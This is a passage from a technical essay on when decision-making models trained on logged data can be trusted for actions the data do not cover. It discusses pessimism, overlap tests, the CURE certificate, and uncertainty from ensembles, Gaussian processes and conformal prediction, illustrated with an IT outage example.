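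Jin and colleagues call the part of the loss that pessimism removes "spurious correlation", because it arises when chance makes a poorly covered action look good. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that this can happen even among actions in the data, since some are covered better than others. Jin and colleagues call the remaining loss "intrinsic uncertainty", which is uncertainty about the best policy itself. For a class of problems with a linear structure, they prove that no method can avoid this loss and that their method comes within certain factors of the best possible result.

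Pessimism weakens the positivity requirement without removing it. A pessimistic planner needs good data only on the best action, but if that action is unsupported, the guarantee puts no useful limit on how much worse the chosen action could be.

The margins also have to hold for all the actions at once. With 100 independent normal errors, the chance that all of them are within two standard deviations is less than 1%, and the chance that all are within three is about 76%. This is why the winning score in the example was still too high on average with the smaller penalty.

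### What caution costs

A rule that penalises unfamiliar plans will also reject good ones. Suppose one of the ten unsupported plans is worth 6 and the model predicts this exactly. A penalty of two standard deviations lowers its score to −4, so it loses to a supported plan worth 0. It would need a prediction of about 10.5 to beat the typical best score among supported plans. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their detector, which may label a pair unknown even where the model is accurate, because the detector can't guarantee that accuracy.

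Pessimism about unsupported actions makes most sense when the supported ones already work well. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the firm's best supported policy is to roll back after a release and restart at other times, which would fix 84% of outages. In the strong world, where failover fixes 95%, ignoring failover lowers the fix rate by 11 percentage points. In the weak world, where failover fixes 5%, adopting it lowers the rate by 79 points. Ignoring failover is therefore the better choice unless the firm has good reason to think it is in the strong world. But if its best supported policy fixed only 20% of outages, ignoring failover would lower the rate by 75 points in the strong world, while adopting it would lower the rate by 15 points in the weak one.

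It also makes more sense for plans that come from a large search, because a top score is then partly evidence of a large error. A gap in the records may itself be a warning, as it is for restarts during a disk rebuild.

The strongest argument against pessimism is that it leaves gaps in the data unfilled. If the firm never uses failover, its next 1,000 outages will contain no failovers, and in the strong world it will have missed about 110 recoveries. Trying failover in 20 outages would lose about 16 recoveries in the weak world, but would almost certainly show which world the firm is in. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty for uncertain actions is the bonus that exploring systems add for such actions, with the sign reversed. Whether to add or subtract it depends on whether the system can learn from a mistake and whether the harm from one would be tolerable. A failed failover usually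 prolongs the outage, but a single restart during a disk rebuild can permanently destroy data.

Pessimism also leaves out useful knowledge when the penalty depends only on how unfamiliar an action is. For example, a penalty based on a count of past failovers leaves out the firm's reason for expecting failover to work after a release. MOPO's cheetah did better than any recorded run because the penalty depended on the model's estimated error, which can be small for an action that nobody has taken. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) likewise weighs a plan's predicted gain against both the model's error and the plan's distance from the data.

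## Warnings computed from the training data

A pessimistic penalty can fail because it relies on the model's estimate of its own errors. An alternative is to check how many records resemble the plan. The simplest way is to count how often each action was taken in the same situation. After a release, for example, the firm's engineers rolled back 300 times, restarted 100 times and never used failover. But few records match exactly when the description of a situation is long, so researchers have proposed several ways to decide which ones are similar enough to count.

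### Estimating how likely each action was

The most common method is to train a classifier that predicts the action from the situation, then use its output as an estimate of P(a | x). Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021) turned this into an automatic test in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*. They sort records into 100 bins by estimated probability, look for bins that contain one action but not the other, and test whether chance could explain each gap. They then use a decision tree to describe the gaps in words. They tried the method on a software company's records of emails to customers, after deleting the recipients whose profiles were 1,500 to 1,800 days old and whose last email was less than 50 days earlier. The method found the gap and recovered the rule that defined it.

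A test like this can easily miss small groups. In the 20 outages with a converted database, no engineer rolled back. If the chance of a rollback were 40%, the overall rate, a group of 20 outages would contain none only about once in 27,000 times, so the test would flag this group. A group of five would contain none about 8% of the time, which is too often to count as evidence.

In one example, *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) similarly treats estimated probabilities ranging from 0.044 to 0.759 as good overlap in the sample, but not as proof that positivity holds in the population. Poor overlap doesn't prove a structural violation either, because chance or an overfitted classifier can also produce it.

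A classifier trained on the firm's log outputs probabilities only for restart and rollback, so the absence of failover is easy to notice. But some programs add one imaginary case of every possible action to avoid zero probabilities. Failover would then get a probability of 1 in 1,003, or about 0.1%, and look rare instead of absent.

When the action is a quantity, such as a dose, a probability density replaces the probability of the action. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026) predicts the dose from the situation and estimates how actual doses are spread around that prediction. This gives the density at any proposed dose, and the analyst rejects doses where it is too low. The result depends on the cut-off, and with a lenient one like Todd and Wolpin's, a case can easily pass with hardly any data to support it. The density also doesn't measure how well results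 from neighbouring doses apply to the proposed dose. Even fairly distant doses may be informative if the effect changes slowly.

### The convex hull test

King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, check whether a forecast has to extrapolate. The convex hull of a dataset is the smallest shape without dents that contains every point. If the points were nails in a board, a rubber band stretched around them would mark its edge. A new case x lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded cases:

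$$x=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

They open with an example that fits a straight line and a curve to data in which x runs from 1 to 2. Both fit about equally well and give similar forecasts in that range, but their forecasts for x = 5 differ widely. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, had proved more generally that forecasts further from the data depend more on the choice of model. The hull test uses neither the outcomes nor a model, so a single check applies to every model that uses the same variables.

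King and Zeng applied the convex hull test to a question political scientists have studied for decades, what would happen if democracies became autocracies and vice versa. Of 5,814 such cases, each a country in a particular year, only 28.4% were inside the convex hull of the data. The hull included an autocratic Poland in 1990 but not an autocratic Canada in 1996.

King and Zeng also re-examined a study of civil wars in which the estimated odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times higher with a large United Nations mission. Estimating the effect of a mission requires predicting how each war that had one would have turned out without it, and how each war that had none would have turned out with one. None of these hypothetical cases was inside the convex hull of the data. King and Zeng added one term to the model so that the effect of a mission could vary with the length of the war. The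 original and modified models gave almost identical predictions of what had actually happened for all but six wars, but their predictions for the opposite choice had very little relation to each other.

The hull result is less informative than it looks, because the test would have rejected these cases even if the wars with and without missions had been very similar. Only seven wars had such a mission, so the imagined case for any other war passes the test only if it is a weighted average of those seven. The model used ten other variables to describe each war, and seven points in ten dimensions enclose no volume, so a new case could fall inside the hull only by an exact coincidence.

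The convex hull test becomes less useful as the number of variables grows. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the test useless once there are more variables than records, because almost every new point is then outside the hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that in high dimensions new points are very unlikely to fall inside the hull, even with much larger datasets. The warning would then apply to almost every plan, so it wouldn't help a planner choose among them.

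With few features, the hull test gives sensible answers about new actions. If engineers never used failover, the variable that records its use is 0 in every record, so any plan with failover lies outside the hull. The test also detects missing combinations. If the data contain plans with neither part, with only part A, and with only part B, a plan with both lies outside the triangle formed by those three points.

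The hull test can miss a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose the payments service had rollbacks at 30–50% of capacity and a few more at 90%. A rollback at 70% would be inside the hull, although nobody had tried one near that level. King and Zeng therefore also measure the distance between two cases by dividing the difference in each variable by that variable's range, then averaging the results. About a quarter of their records were close to a fully democratic Hungary in 1989, but almost none were close to a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996.

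Nicholas Sambanis, who co-wrote the civil war study, and Alexander Michaelides proposed other measures that rely on assumptions about the model. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng accepted that the hull test may be too conservative if those assumptions are correct, but replied that researchers usually can't be sure they are. The test can wrongly reject forecasts like the one for PROGRESA. The subsidy was zero for every family in the control villages, so a hull that includes the subsidy as a variable excludes all subsidised families. Most of those families had close matches on income and child wage, the variables from Todd and Wolpin's theory.

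### Trees that abstain and effective data points

Some methods give no estimate where there is too little data. In *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024) use a decision tree to split a population into groups. Each split uses the variable that differs most between treated and untreated people. The method then marks final groups that contain too few of either and leaves them out of the estimate. The splits describe the excluded groups in readable terms, such as "over 80 with kidney disease". The method compares only two actions, and the user sets the thresholds. For failover, it would exclude every group because none would contain enough treated cases. That result is correct, but the count of zero treated cases already shows the problem.

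Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, developed a more flexible measure with continuous treatments in mind. Each record counts for between 0 and 1 effective data points, depending on its distance d from the proposed case. The analyst chooses a half distance h, at which a record counts for half. With their recommended bell-shaped weighting and a single variable, the total is

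$$\text{effective data points}=\sum_i 2^{-(d_i/h)^2}$$

If the proposal is to raise a database's connection limit to 5,000, and all 12 earlier increases set it to 400, a half distance of 100 connections makes the 12 cases count for practically nothing. They count as 0.3 data points with a half distance of 2,000, and as 6.7 with a half distance of 5,000. As with the limit L on how fast outcomes can change, the answer depends largely on the analyst's judgement, in this case about similarity. Ring and Schomaker suggest a half distance of half a standard deviation for the action and one standard deviation for the other variables, and halving both for a worst case.

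They tried the measure on data from 58 children with HIV, asking what would happen if the concentration of the drug efavirenz midway between doses were 1 mg per litre. When they took account of how fast each child breaks the drug down, the slow metabolisers had almost no support. This is a structural violation, because on a normal dose these children's concentration can't fall that low in 12 hours. For a concentration that jumps to 10 mg per litre at one of four visits, the measure showed almost no support from that visit onwards.

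Ring and Schomaker acknowledge that the measure counts a tight cluster of records the same as an equal number spread around the new case, although the cluster is less informative. With 100 variables, it may also not count a patient who matches the new case on everything except sex. The measure also requires a distance between actions, so the analyst would have to decide how far failover is from a rollback, which can't be determined from the log.

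### CURE's certificate

Whether data are thin or plentiful, the risk of harm also depends on how accurate the predictor is. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* introduces CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), a method that takes both into account for world models that generate a video of what would follow each action. The planner scores these videos and favours the action with the best predicted result, while giving some preference to actions that are common in the data.

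The importance weight α_π accounts for support. It is again the planner's probability of an action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of that action. For a rule that always takes action b, α_b is 1 / P(b | x) on records of b and 0 on all others.

The second ingredient is the model's error. Let δ(x, a) be the true value of action a in scene x minus its predicted value, after subtracting the average error across all the actions available in that scene. Subtracting the average removes any error shared by every action, which wouldn't affect the choice. The overall error ε is the root mean square of δ across the training data. CURE estimates ε from held-out clips.

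Suppose we want to know whether the planner does better than always taking action b. The model predicts some gain, and the true gain differs from it by the average of (α_π − α_b)δ across the records. By a standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, this average can't be larger than ε times the root mean square of α_π − α_b, which the double bars below denote. Subtracting that product gives the certificate:

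$$\text{Cert}_b=\underbrace{E\bigl[\hat u_\pi(x)-\hat u(x,b)\bigr]}_{\text{predicted gain}}-\underbrace{\hat\varepsilon\,\lVert\hat\alpha_b-\hat\alpha_\pi\rVert}_{\text{error}\,\times\,\text{difference in weights}}$$

Here û(x, b) is the predicted value of action b, û_π(x) is the predicted value of the planner's choice, and the other symbols with hats are also estimates. If the certificate is above zero, the planner should do better than b even in the worst case for the model's errors.

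As an invented example, suppose a model forecasts that rollback fixes 90% of post-release outages and failover 60%. The planner always rolls back, the engineers rolled back 75% of the time, and the model's error is 5 percentage points. The predicted gain over failover is always 30 points, but the certificate depends on how often engineers used failover:

| Failover's share of the records | Difference in weights | Certificate |
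|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | +17 points |
| 5% | 4.6 | +7 points |
| 1% | 10.1 | −20 points |
| 0% | infinite | none |

In the last row, the log contains no failovers, so the error of 5 points measures only how well the model predicts restarts and rollbacks. The model's forecast for failover could be wrong by any amount without changing the measured error.

### From certificate to action

CURE first trains three versions of the world model on the same clips. The standard version weights all clips equally. The debiased version gives more weight to clips of rare actions, to imitate data in which every action was equally common. The third version gives most weight to clips of the actions the planner favours.

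Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed this reweighting in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*. Their guarantee for it has its own overlap condition, which rules out actions with probability zero. When several objects move at once, the condition applies to the combination of their actions, so it fails if the combination has no support, even if each action is common on its own.

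CURE first checks whether each version can be certified. A version passes if its certificate is above −τ for every action on the planner's list, where τ is a small loss the user will tolerate. If more than one version passes, CURE keeps the one with the largest margin, and it uses this comparison to determine whether reweighting helps.

CURE next decides whether to run more simulations. In each scene, it looks for other actions whose predicted values are within 2ε of the best one's. If there are none, the planner acts. If there are some and the data cover them, CURE generates more videos of each and considers more candidates. If the data don't cover one of them, more simulation can't determine which action is best, so CURE requests new data.

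It also asks for new data when no version passes and the model predicts that the planner beats some poorly supported action, because the records can't back up that prediction. Somebody then has to carry out the poorly supported actions and record the results. To divide up the new clips, CURE calculates a shortfall for each action. With n clips, k possible actions and a cap M on the weight, the shortfall is

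$$d(x,b)=n\left[\frac{1}{kM}-\hat P(b\mid x)\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The weight in question compares the data with a policy that picks all k actions equally often, so it is 1/(kP) and stays within the cap if P is at least 1/(kM). With 10,000 clips, 16 actions and a cap of 10, that is 1/160, or 0.625% of the clips. An action that nobody has taken is therefore short by 62.5 clips, or about 63, and one with 30 clips needs about 33 more.

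The target of 63 clips is reasonable in this example because that many are enough to estimate a success rate with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. But the formula sets the target as a share of the data. With a million clips of the old actions instead of 10,000, the target would be 6,250 clips of the new one, even though the extra records don't make the new action any harder to evaluate. The shortfall is therefore more useful for dividing a fixed number of trials among actions than for deciding how many trials are enough.

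### How well the certificate worked

The most detailed results come from a simulated version of Language-Table, in which a robot arm pushes a block towards a target. The researchers set the level of support by changing how often the behaviour policy departed from its default action. It did so in 0.5% of clips for low support, 5% for partial and 25% for high. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

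Of the planner's decisions, 22% passed the certificate, and these had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. When the same share of decisions was selected by PSNR, a standard measure of how closely a video matches the real one, the decisions with the best videos had a higher regret (0.49) than the rest (0.26).

Some of the certificate's success came from separating the datasets by level of support, which could have been done by counting clips. It passed 4% of decisions at low support, 25% at partial support and 37% at high support. Regret was about 0.7 at low support and near zero at high support, so decisions picked at random from each dataset at those rates would also have had low regret. Based on the published averages, their average regret would have been roughly 0.13, compared with 0.37 for the remaining decisions.

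The certificate gives information that a count doesn't, because it also ranked decisions made by the same model. Its rank correlation with regret across those decisions was −0.40, compared with −0.03 for PSNR. The certificate had a similar correlation (−0.38) within each support level on CogVideoX-2B, a much larger video model.

More computation helped only where there were data. At partial support, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the regret of the model trained for the planner's own choices from 0.39 to 0.18. At low support, the standard model's regret rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Reweighting likewise cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17 at partial support and made almost no difference at low support, but it did help at low support in two other tasks, including one with videos of a real robot.

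New data made the biggest difference at low support. Collecting 300 clips where support was missing cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The researchers also compared ways of choosing the 300 clips:

| Source of the new clips | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|
| Actions with missing support (CURE) | 0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranked best | 0.34 |
| More of the usual behaviour | 0.38 |
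| Where the model was most uncertain | 0.38 |
| The planner's own choices | 0.41 |

Choosing clips by the model's uncertainty did no better than recording more of the usual behaviour, which supports measuring support from the data. But spreading the clips equally over all actions did almost as well as CURE's rule. The researchers explain that almost every action needed data at low support, so there was little to gain from choosing carefully. When a budget had to cover all three support levels, an even split needed 900 clips to match CURE's result with 600.

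Averaged over four tasks, CURE's regret at low support was 0.39, compared with 0.69 for the standard model. Collecting data without the other steps reduced regret to 0.44, so most of the improvement came from trying the neglected actions. The best pessimistic rule, which used ten world models and the same data, had a regret of 0.43.

### What CURE does with an absent action

Even with "low support", 0.5% of clips in these experiments departed from the default. The results therefore show how CURE handles rare actions, but are weaker evidence about actions that are completely missing. In the tests on real robot video, nobody could carry out the actions the robot hadn't taken, so a separate model scored them.

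CURE guarantees that the regret of a single decision is at most τ if the certificate is above −τ for every covered action, meaning every action whose weight is within the cap. Failover isn't covered, so CURE could correctly certify a decision to roll back even in the strong world, where failover would fix more outages. It would flag failover as lacking support and recommend trials, but it couldn't evaluate failover until someone had run them. Nobody should run such trials if the missing action is a restart during a disk rebuild.

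The method also assumes no unmeasured confounding. Suppose operators pushed a block only when they could see that it was loose, and the recorded images don't show whether it was loose. The model would learn that pushing works well, and the held-out clips would show the same pattern because the same operators produced them. The estimated error would be small and the certificate could pass.

Finally, the planner picks one action from a fixed list and applies it for the whole video, whereas an agent that writes its own plans has no such list.

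### Actions written as text or code

Plans written as text or code rarely repeat earlier wording exactly, and ordinary importance weights would treat "restart the servers" and "reboot the machines" as unrelated actions.

CURE's shortfall formula also stops making sense here. With 10,000 records, a cap of 10 and a million possible commands instead of 16 actions, an untried command is short by 0.001 records. The method would still flag every untried command, but its formula would imply that each needs practically no more data.

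Support therefore has to refer to some representation of the action instead of its exact wording. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, showed how to do this for logged decisions such as film recommendations. They describe each action by an embedding e, which could be a category or a list of numbers, and calculate weights for the embedding:

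$$w(x,e)=\frac{p(e\mid x,\pi)}{p(e\mid x,P)}$$

The top is the probability that the planner's action has embedding e, and the bottom is the same probability under the behaviour policy P.

In their example, the behaviour policy never takes the first of three actions, takes the second 20% of the time and the third 80%. The new plan takes the first 20% of the time and the second 80%. An ordinary weight for the first action would need a division by zero. But each action can fall into any of three categories, with different probabilities, so every category occurs in the log:

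| Category | Share in the log | Share under the plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |

An analyst can now estimate the value of a plan that includes an action nobody has taken, provided that the action influences the outcome only through its embedding. Saito and Joachims call this assumption "no direct effect" and note that it is difficult to verify in practice. The theory behind the PROGRESA forecast made the same kind of assumption about income and wages. If the assumption is false, the error tends to be larger for plans that differ more from past behaviour, which are the plans for which the method is most needed.

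A more detailed embedding makes the assumption more plausible but removes the support. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) found that with fine-grained embeddings, these weights become almost the same as ordinary ones. The paper's method weights broad clusters of actions and uses a fitted model for the differences within each cluster. In simulations with up to 900 unsupported actions, it was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. But the fitted model has to predict any effect specific to a new action, and the log has no outcomes to check that prediction against.

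For text and code, the obvious choice is an embedding from a language model, which turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. These embeddings are good at ignoring trivial differences. In *CreativeBench* (2026), renaming a variable moved a program's embedding by only 0.0008 and reformatting it by 0.0045, while different models' solutions to the same task were 0.08 apart on average. (The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.)

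Embedding similarities can also miss differences that matter. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may" to "may very well" in a sentence saying that funding may be available gave a similarity of 0.96, but negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to embeddings that mainly capture the topic. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026), functions with a security flaw and their repaired versions typically had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99.

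Suppose the firm has run the command "restart the servers unless a disk is rebuilding" 400 times without trouble, and an agent proposes "restart the servers while a disk is rebuilding", which destroys data 60% of the time. If the similarity between the two commands is 0.98, as it was for the negated sentence, and the analyst chooses a half distance of 0.05, Ring and Schomaker's formula gives the new command about 358 effective data points. A harmless rewording of the original command with a similarity of 0.96 gets 257, so it would look less well supported than the command that destroys data.

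A different embedding model might separate the two commands but miss other differences. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) found that models tuned to find code by its function consistently give little weight to how the code works, and that the details they underweight vary by model. Changes to a program's control flow often had little effect on the embedding, while adding code that does nothing had one of the largest effects. A support check based on such an embedding could flag the addition of code that does nothing and miss a change in the order of operations.

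The firm could instead describe each command by what it does, such as which machines it stops and whether their disks are rebuilding. The two restart commands would then be far apart, and the dangerous one would have few or no precedents. But somebody has to know that disk rebuilds matter to include them, and there is little reason to think of them when the log has hardly any restarts during rebuilds.

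## Warnings from the predictor's own uncertainty

Someone running a support check has to decide which records are similar enough to a plan to count as support for it. This judgment would be unnecessary if the predictor's own uncertainty rose whenever a plan was unlike its data. Many systems report uncertainty with each forecast, but a forecast can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to missing data.

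### Noise and ignorance

Suppose another firm has tried a remedy in 1,000 outages and it worked in 500. That firm forecasts a 50% chance that the remedy will fix the next outage. The firm that has never tried failover might also forecast 50%, because it thinks the strong world, where failover fixes 95% of outages, and the weak world, where it fixes 5%, are equally likely. The firm with 1,000 trials would learn almost nothing from one more, but the firm with none could almost certainly learn which world it is in from a handful of failovers.

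The uncertainty about the well-tested remedy is noise, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty about failover is mostly ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. If M is the true state of the world, which the forecaster doesn't know, the variance of the outcome splits into the two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid M)]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid M])}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

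| Remedy | Forecast | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried 1,000 times | 50% | 0.25 | almost 0 |
| Failover | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The forecast and the total are the same in both rows, so neither can warn that failover lacks support. Only the last column can.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that a common textbook definition of ignorance, as the uncertainty that more data would remove, fails when data are missing altogether. In Young's example, every training record comes from one situation, where the outcome is a coin flip. In a second situation, the outcome depends on a hidden fact that has no effect in the first. More records from the first situation never reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes all of it.

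Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove. Ignorance about failover is of the second kind. If a system reports a single figure for both, the firm can't use it to decide whether to keep recording outages or run a trial. Young also notes that a predictor in this position passes every calibration test, which compares stated probabilities with how often things happen.

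### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats the outcomes of nearby cases as correlated. The analyst supplies the records, a measure of distance and a rule for how quickly the correlation fades with distance. For a new case, the model returns a forecast and a standard deviation that grows with the case's distance from the data.

Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, apply this to treatments that some kinds of patient happen not to have received. They work through a case with one treated and one untreated person, a distance d apart. If we take outcomes without treatment as known, the variance of the untreated person's estimated treatment effect is

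$$\eta^2\left[1-\frac{\eta^2}{\eta^2+\sigma^2}\,e^{-(d/\ell)^2}\right]$$

Here η is the standard deviation of the effect before seeing the data, σ is the noise in the outcome, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far a record's influence reaches. If η is 10 points and σ is 5, the standard deviation after seeing the data is 4.5 points when the two people are identical, 8.4 when they are one length scale apart, and 9.9 when they are two apart. Beyond that, the treated person's record has practically no influence.

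In simulations with poor overlap, the Gaussian process worked much better than methods built on decision trees. In the hardest of one set of scenarios, its 95% intervals contained the true average effect in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated datasets, compared with 12% to 71% for three tree-based methods. A fourth method, which added smooth curves to the trees, reached 99.8%, but its reported standard deviation was twice the Gaussian process's.

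Wang, He and Hahn (2022), in *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference*, explain why tree models predict badly outside the data. A tree sorts cases into groups and predicts a single value for each group. For a case outside the data, it repeats the value of the group at the edge, however far away the case is, and standard tree models greatly understate the uncertainty of that prediction. To fix this, they fit a Gaussian process inside each group.

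A Gaussian process's warning still depends on assumptions. The standard deviation can never exceed η, which Zhu and colleagues' model learns partly from the treatment effects in its data, so if an action had much larger effects, they would fall outside the model's intervals. The length scale, like the limit L, is an assumption about how fast outcomes change, and both would be wrong at a threshold such as the one caused by empty caches. Far from the data, this model's forecast also returns to zero effect, which would make a restart during a disk rebuild look safe when it is dangerous.

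Zhu and colleagues designed the method for random violations, where they expect the missing cases to be fairly close to recorded ones. The firm would again have to invent a distance between failover and rollback to use the method for failover.

### How an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

With neural networks, researchers more often use an ensemble. They train several copies of a network on the same records, starting each from different random weights, and compare the forecasts. They estimate the noise by averaging the variances that the copies predict, and the ignorance by calculating the variance of the forecasts across copies (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). The survey reports that ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs better than approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks. The reasoning is that training on the same records makes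 the copies' forecasts agree where there are data but allows them to differ elsewhere.

Nothing forces the models' predictions to differ for an action absent from the data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement between models does not explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs.

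Models' forecasts can agree closely and still be far off, as the proposal to raise a database's connection limit to 5,000 shows. Suppose we fit five straight-line models to different samples of the firm's log, which has no records above 400 connections. Their estimates of the memory each connection needs are 9.9, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.1 megabytes, so their forecasts for 5,000 connections all lie between 49.5 and 50.5 gigabytes. If every connection needs 20 megabytes once there are more than 1,000, the true figure is 100 gigabytes. The error is about 100 times the standard deviation of the forecasts, and more records of the same kind would bring the forecasts even closer together.

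Five tree-based models would also agree with each other, predicting about 4 gigabytes, the demand at 400 connections. A mix of linear and tree-based models would disagree widely. That disagreement would be a useful warning, but it would appear only because somebody had chosen models that make different assumptions about what happens beyond the data.

Young measured the same problem in ensembles of eight small networks, using a noisy version of the coin example. On a scale where total uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is 0.69, the true ignorance was 0.37 throughout training, but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.23 early on to 0.00035 at the end. A well-trained network learns that 50% is the best forecast when the data contain no clue, so all eight ended up forecasting almost exactly that.

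With a completely new action, the disagreement among the networks may depend on their starting weights. If the input for failover is 0 in every record, the data never change the weights attached to it, so each network keeps its random starting values for those weights. Young proves that in a simple linear version of this situation, doubling the scale of the starting weights doubles the spread of the forecasts, regardless of how uncertain the action's effect really is. If training also shrinks unused weights, as it often does, the networks may all predict that failover has no effect.

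Similar failures appear in more realistic models. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensemble members learned almost the same function despite their different weights, and still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors grew. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) suggests that a similar loss of diversity among members may explain why ensembles understate uncertainty in extreme extrapolation, and that measures of distance from the data might help. Ensembles can also mistake their own errors for noise in the data. In a synthetic test with almost no noise, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) found that systematic forecast errors inflated the estimate of noise while the estimate of ignorance stayed low.

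### Do the warnings rise in world models?

A world model feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so the error from an unfamiliar action at the start can grow over many steps. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble tracks this error. They used world models that compress images into a short internal description, on four simulated control tasks. They had each trained model predict 50 steps ahead from ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting points, then ran the same actions in the simulator.

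The disagreement began high from unfamiliar starting points but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar ones. Meanwhile, the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones, and the model predicted more reward than the actions earned. The imagined future probably drifts back to states common in the model's training data, where the members' predictions agree, while the real robot is in a different state. In a comparison model that predicted physical positions directly, the imagined run became unstable and the uncertainty stayed high.

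Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting points for their high disagreement, so some fall in disagreement was to be expected. That doesn't explain why it stayed low as the errors grew. For a proposed plan, it is sensible to check the disagreement at the first unusual action, because an average over the whole imagined future could hide a high value there.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, compared warnings from four world models directly on unfamiliar actions. They started from real situations, replaced the agent's actions with random ones, and measured how much each signal rose. They also introduced LucidWM, which changes how a world model learns. It treats the network's outputs as amounts of evidence for each possible next state, and calculates its doubt from the total S:

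$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

W is a constant, which they set to 2. With no evidence the doubt is 100%, and with 198 units it is 1%. Training pushes the evidence towards zero except where recorded transitions hold it up. The table gives the signal under random actions divided by the signal under the original ones, so 1 means no response. Each range covers three control tasks:

| World model | Spread of predicted probabilities (entropy) | Ensemble disagreement | LucidWM's doubt |
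|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.03–1.14 | 0.91–1.04 | 1.30–2.33 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.88–1.01 | 0.96–1.33 | 1.53–3.11 |
| EMERALD | 1.02–1.55 | 1.34–1.72 | 2.06–3.67 |
| OC-STORM | 1.27–2.74 | 0.86–4.18 | 2.29–5.62 |

The usual uncertainty signals barely changed in the first two world models, and some decreased. They did better in the other two, so a signal that works in one design may not work in another. LucidWM's uncertainty rose every time. In a separate test, LucidWM raised an alarm before each of 20 falls by a simulated robot, while an entropy-based alarm missed all 20.

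LucidWM also multiplies trust from step to step, so a doubtful action early in a plan lowers the trust in everything after it. This addresses the problem that Berger and colleagues found, although some of the benefit comes from distrusting later steps. Dropping the least trusted fifth of imagined steps reduced the average error, but dropping the latest steps worked as well. Among steps equally far into the future, dropping the least trusted ones still reduced the error by up to 23%.

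A larger average signal doesn't show that an alarm would catch a particular bad plan. Random movements of a simulated robot are only mildly new to the model, because it has seen the same joints move in other ways. None of these tests used an action as new as failover. Researchers have also used model uncertainty to decide which data to collect, but this hasn't always helped, as CURE's tests showed.

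### Conformal prediction and the return of overlap

Conformal prediction uses held-out records to turn any predictor's forecasts into intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a firm has a model that forecasts how many minutes an outage will last. The firm compares the model's forecasts with 99 held-out outages and finds that the 90th smallest error is 6 minutes. For a new outage with a forecast of 10 minutes, the interval is 4 to 16 minutes. If the new outage comes from the same process as the held-out ones, intervals built this way will contain the true duration at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor.

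*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that ordinary calibration can fail when a planner uses the model, because the planner favors actions for which the model predicts good results. It calls conformal methods a partial solution and recommends rechecking the model's confidence whenever the policy changes.

The standard correction uses importance weights. Held-out record i receives the share

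$$p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j+w_{\text{new}}}$$

where each w is an importance weight. The new case takes the remaining share, and the method treats its error as unlimited because nobody has seen it. The interval must be wide enough to cover 90% of the total.

Suppose the planner always uses some rare remedy, and n equally weighted held-out outages had that remedy. Those outages and the new case each get 1/(n + 1) of the total weight. The recorded errors can make up at least 90% of that weight only if n is at least nine. With fewer outages, the interval has no upper limit.

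There are no such records for failover, so computing the new case's weight would require dividing by zero. Giving the new case all the weight produces an interval that includes every possible duration, which is correct but gives the firm no new information. The unweighted version would still give an interval of 4 to 16 minutes, based only on errors from restarts and rollbacks. The method can't substitute for overlap, because its guarantee for a changed policy depends on overlap.

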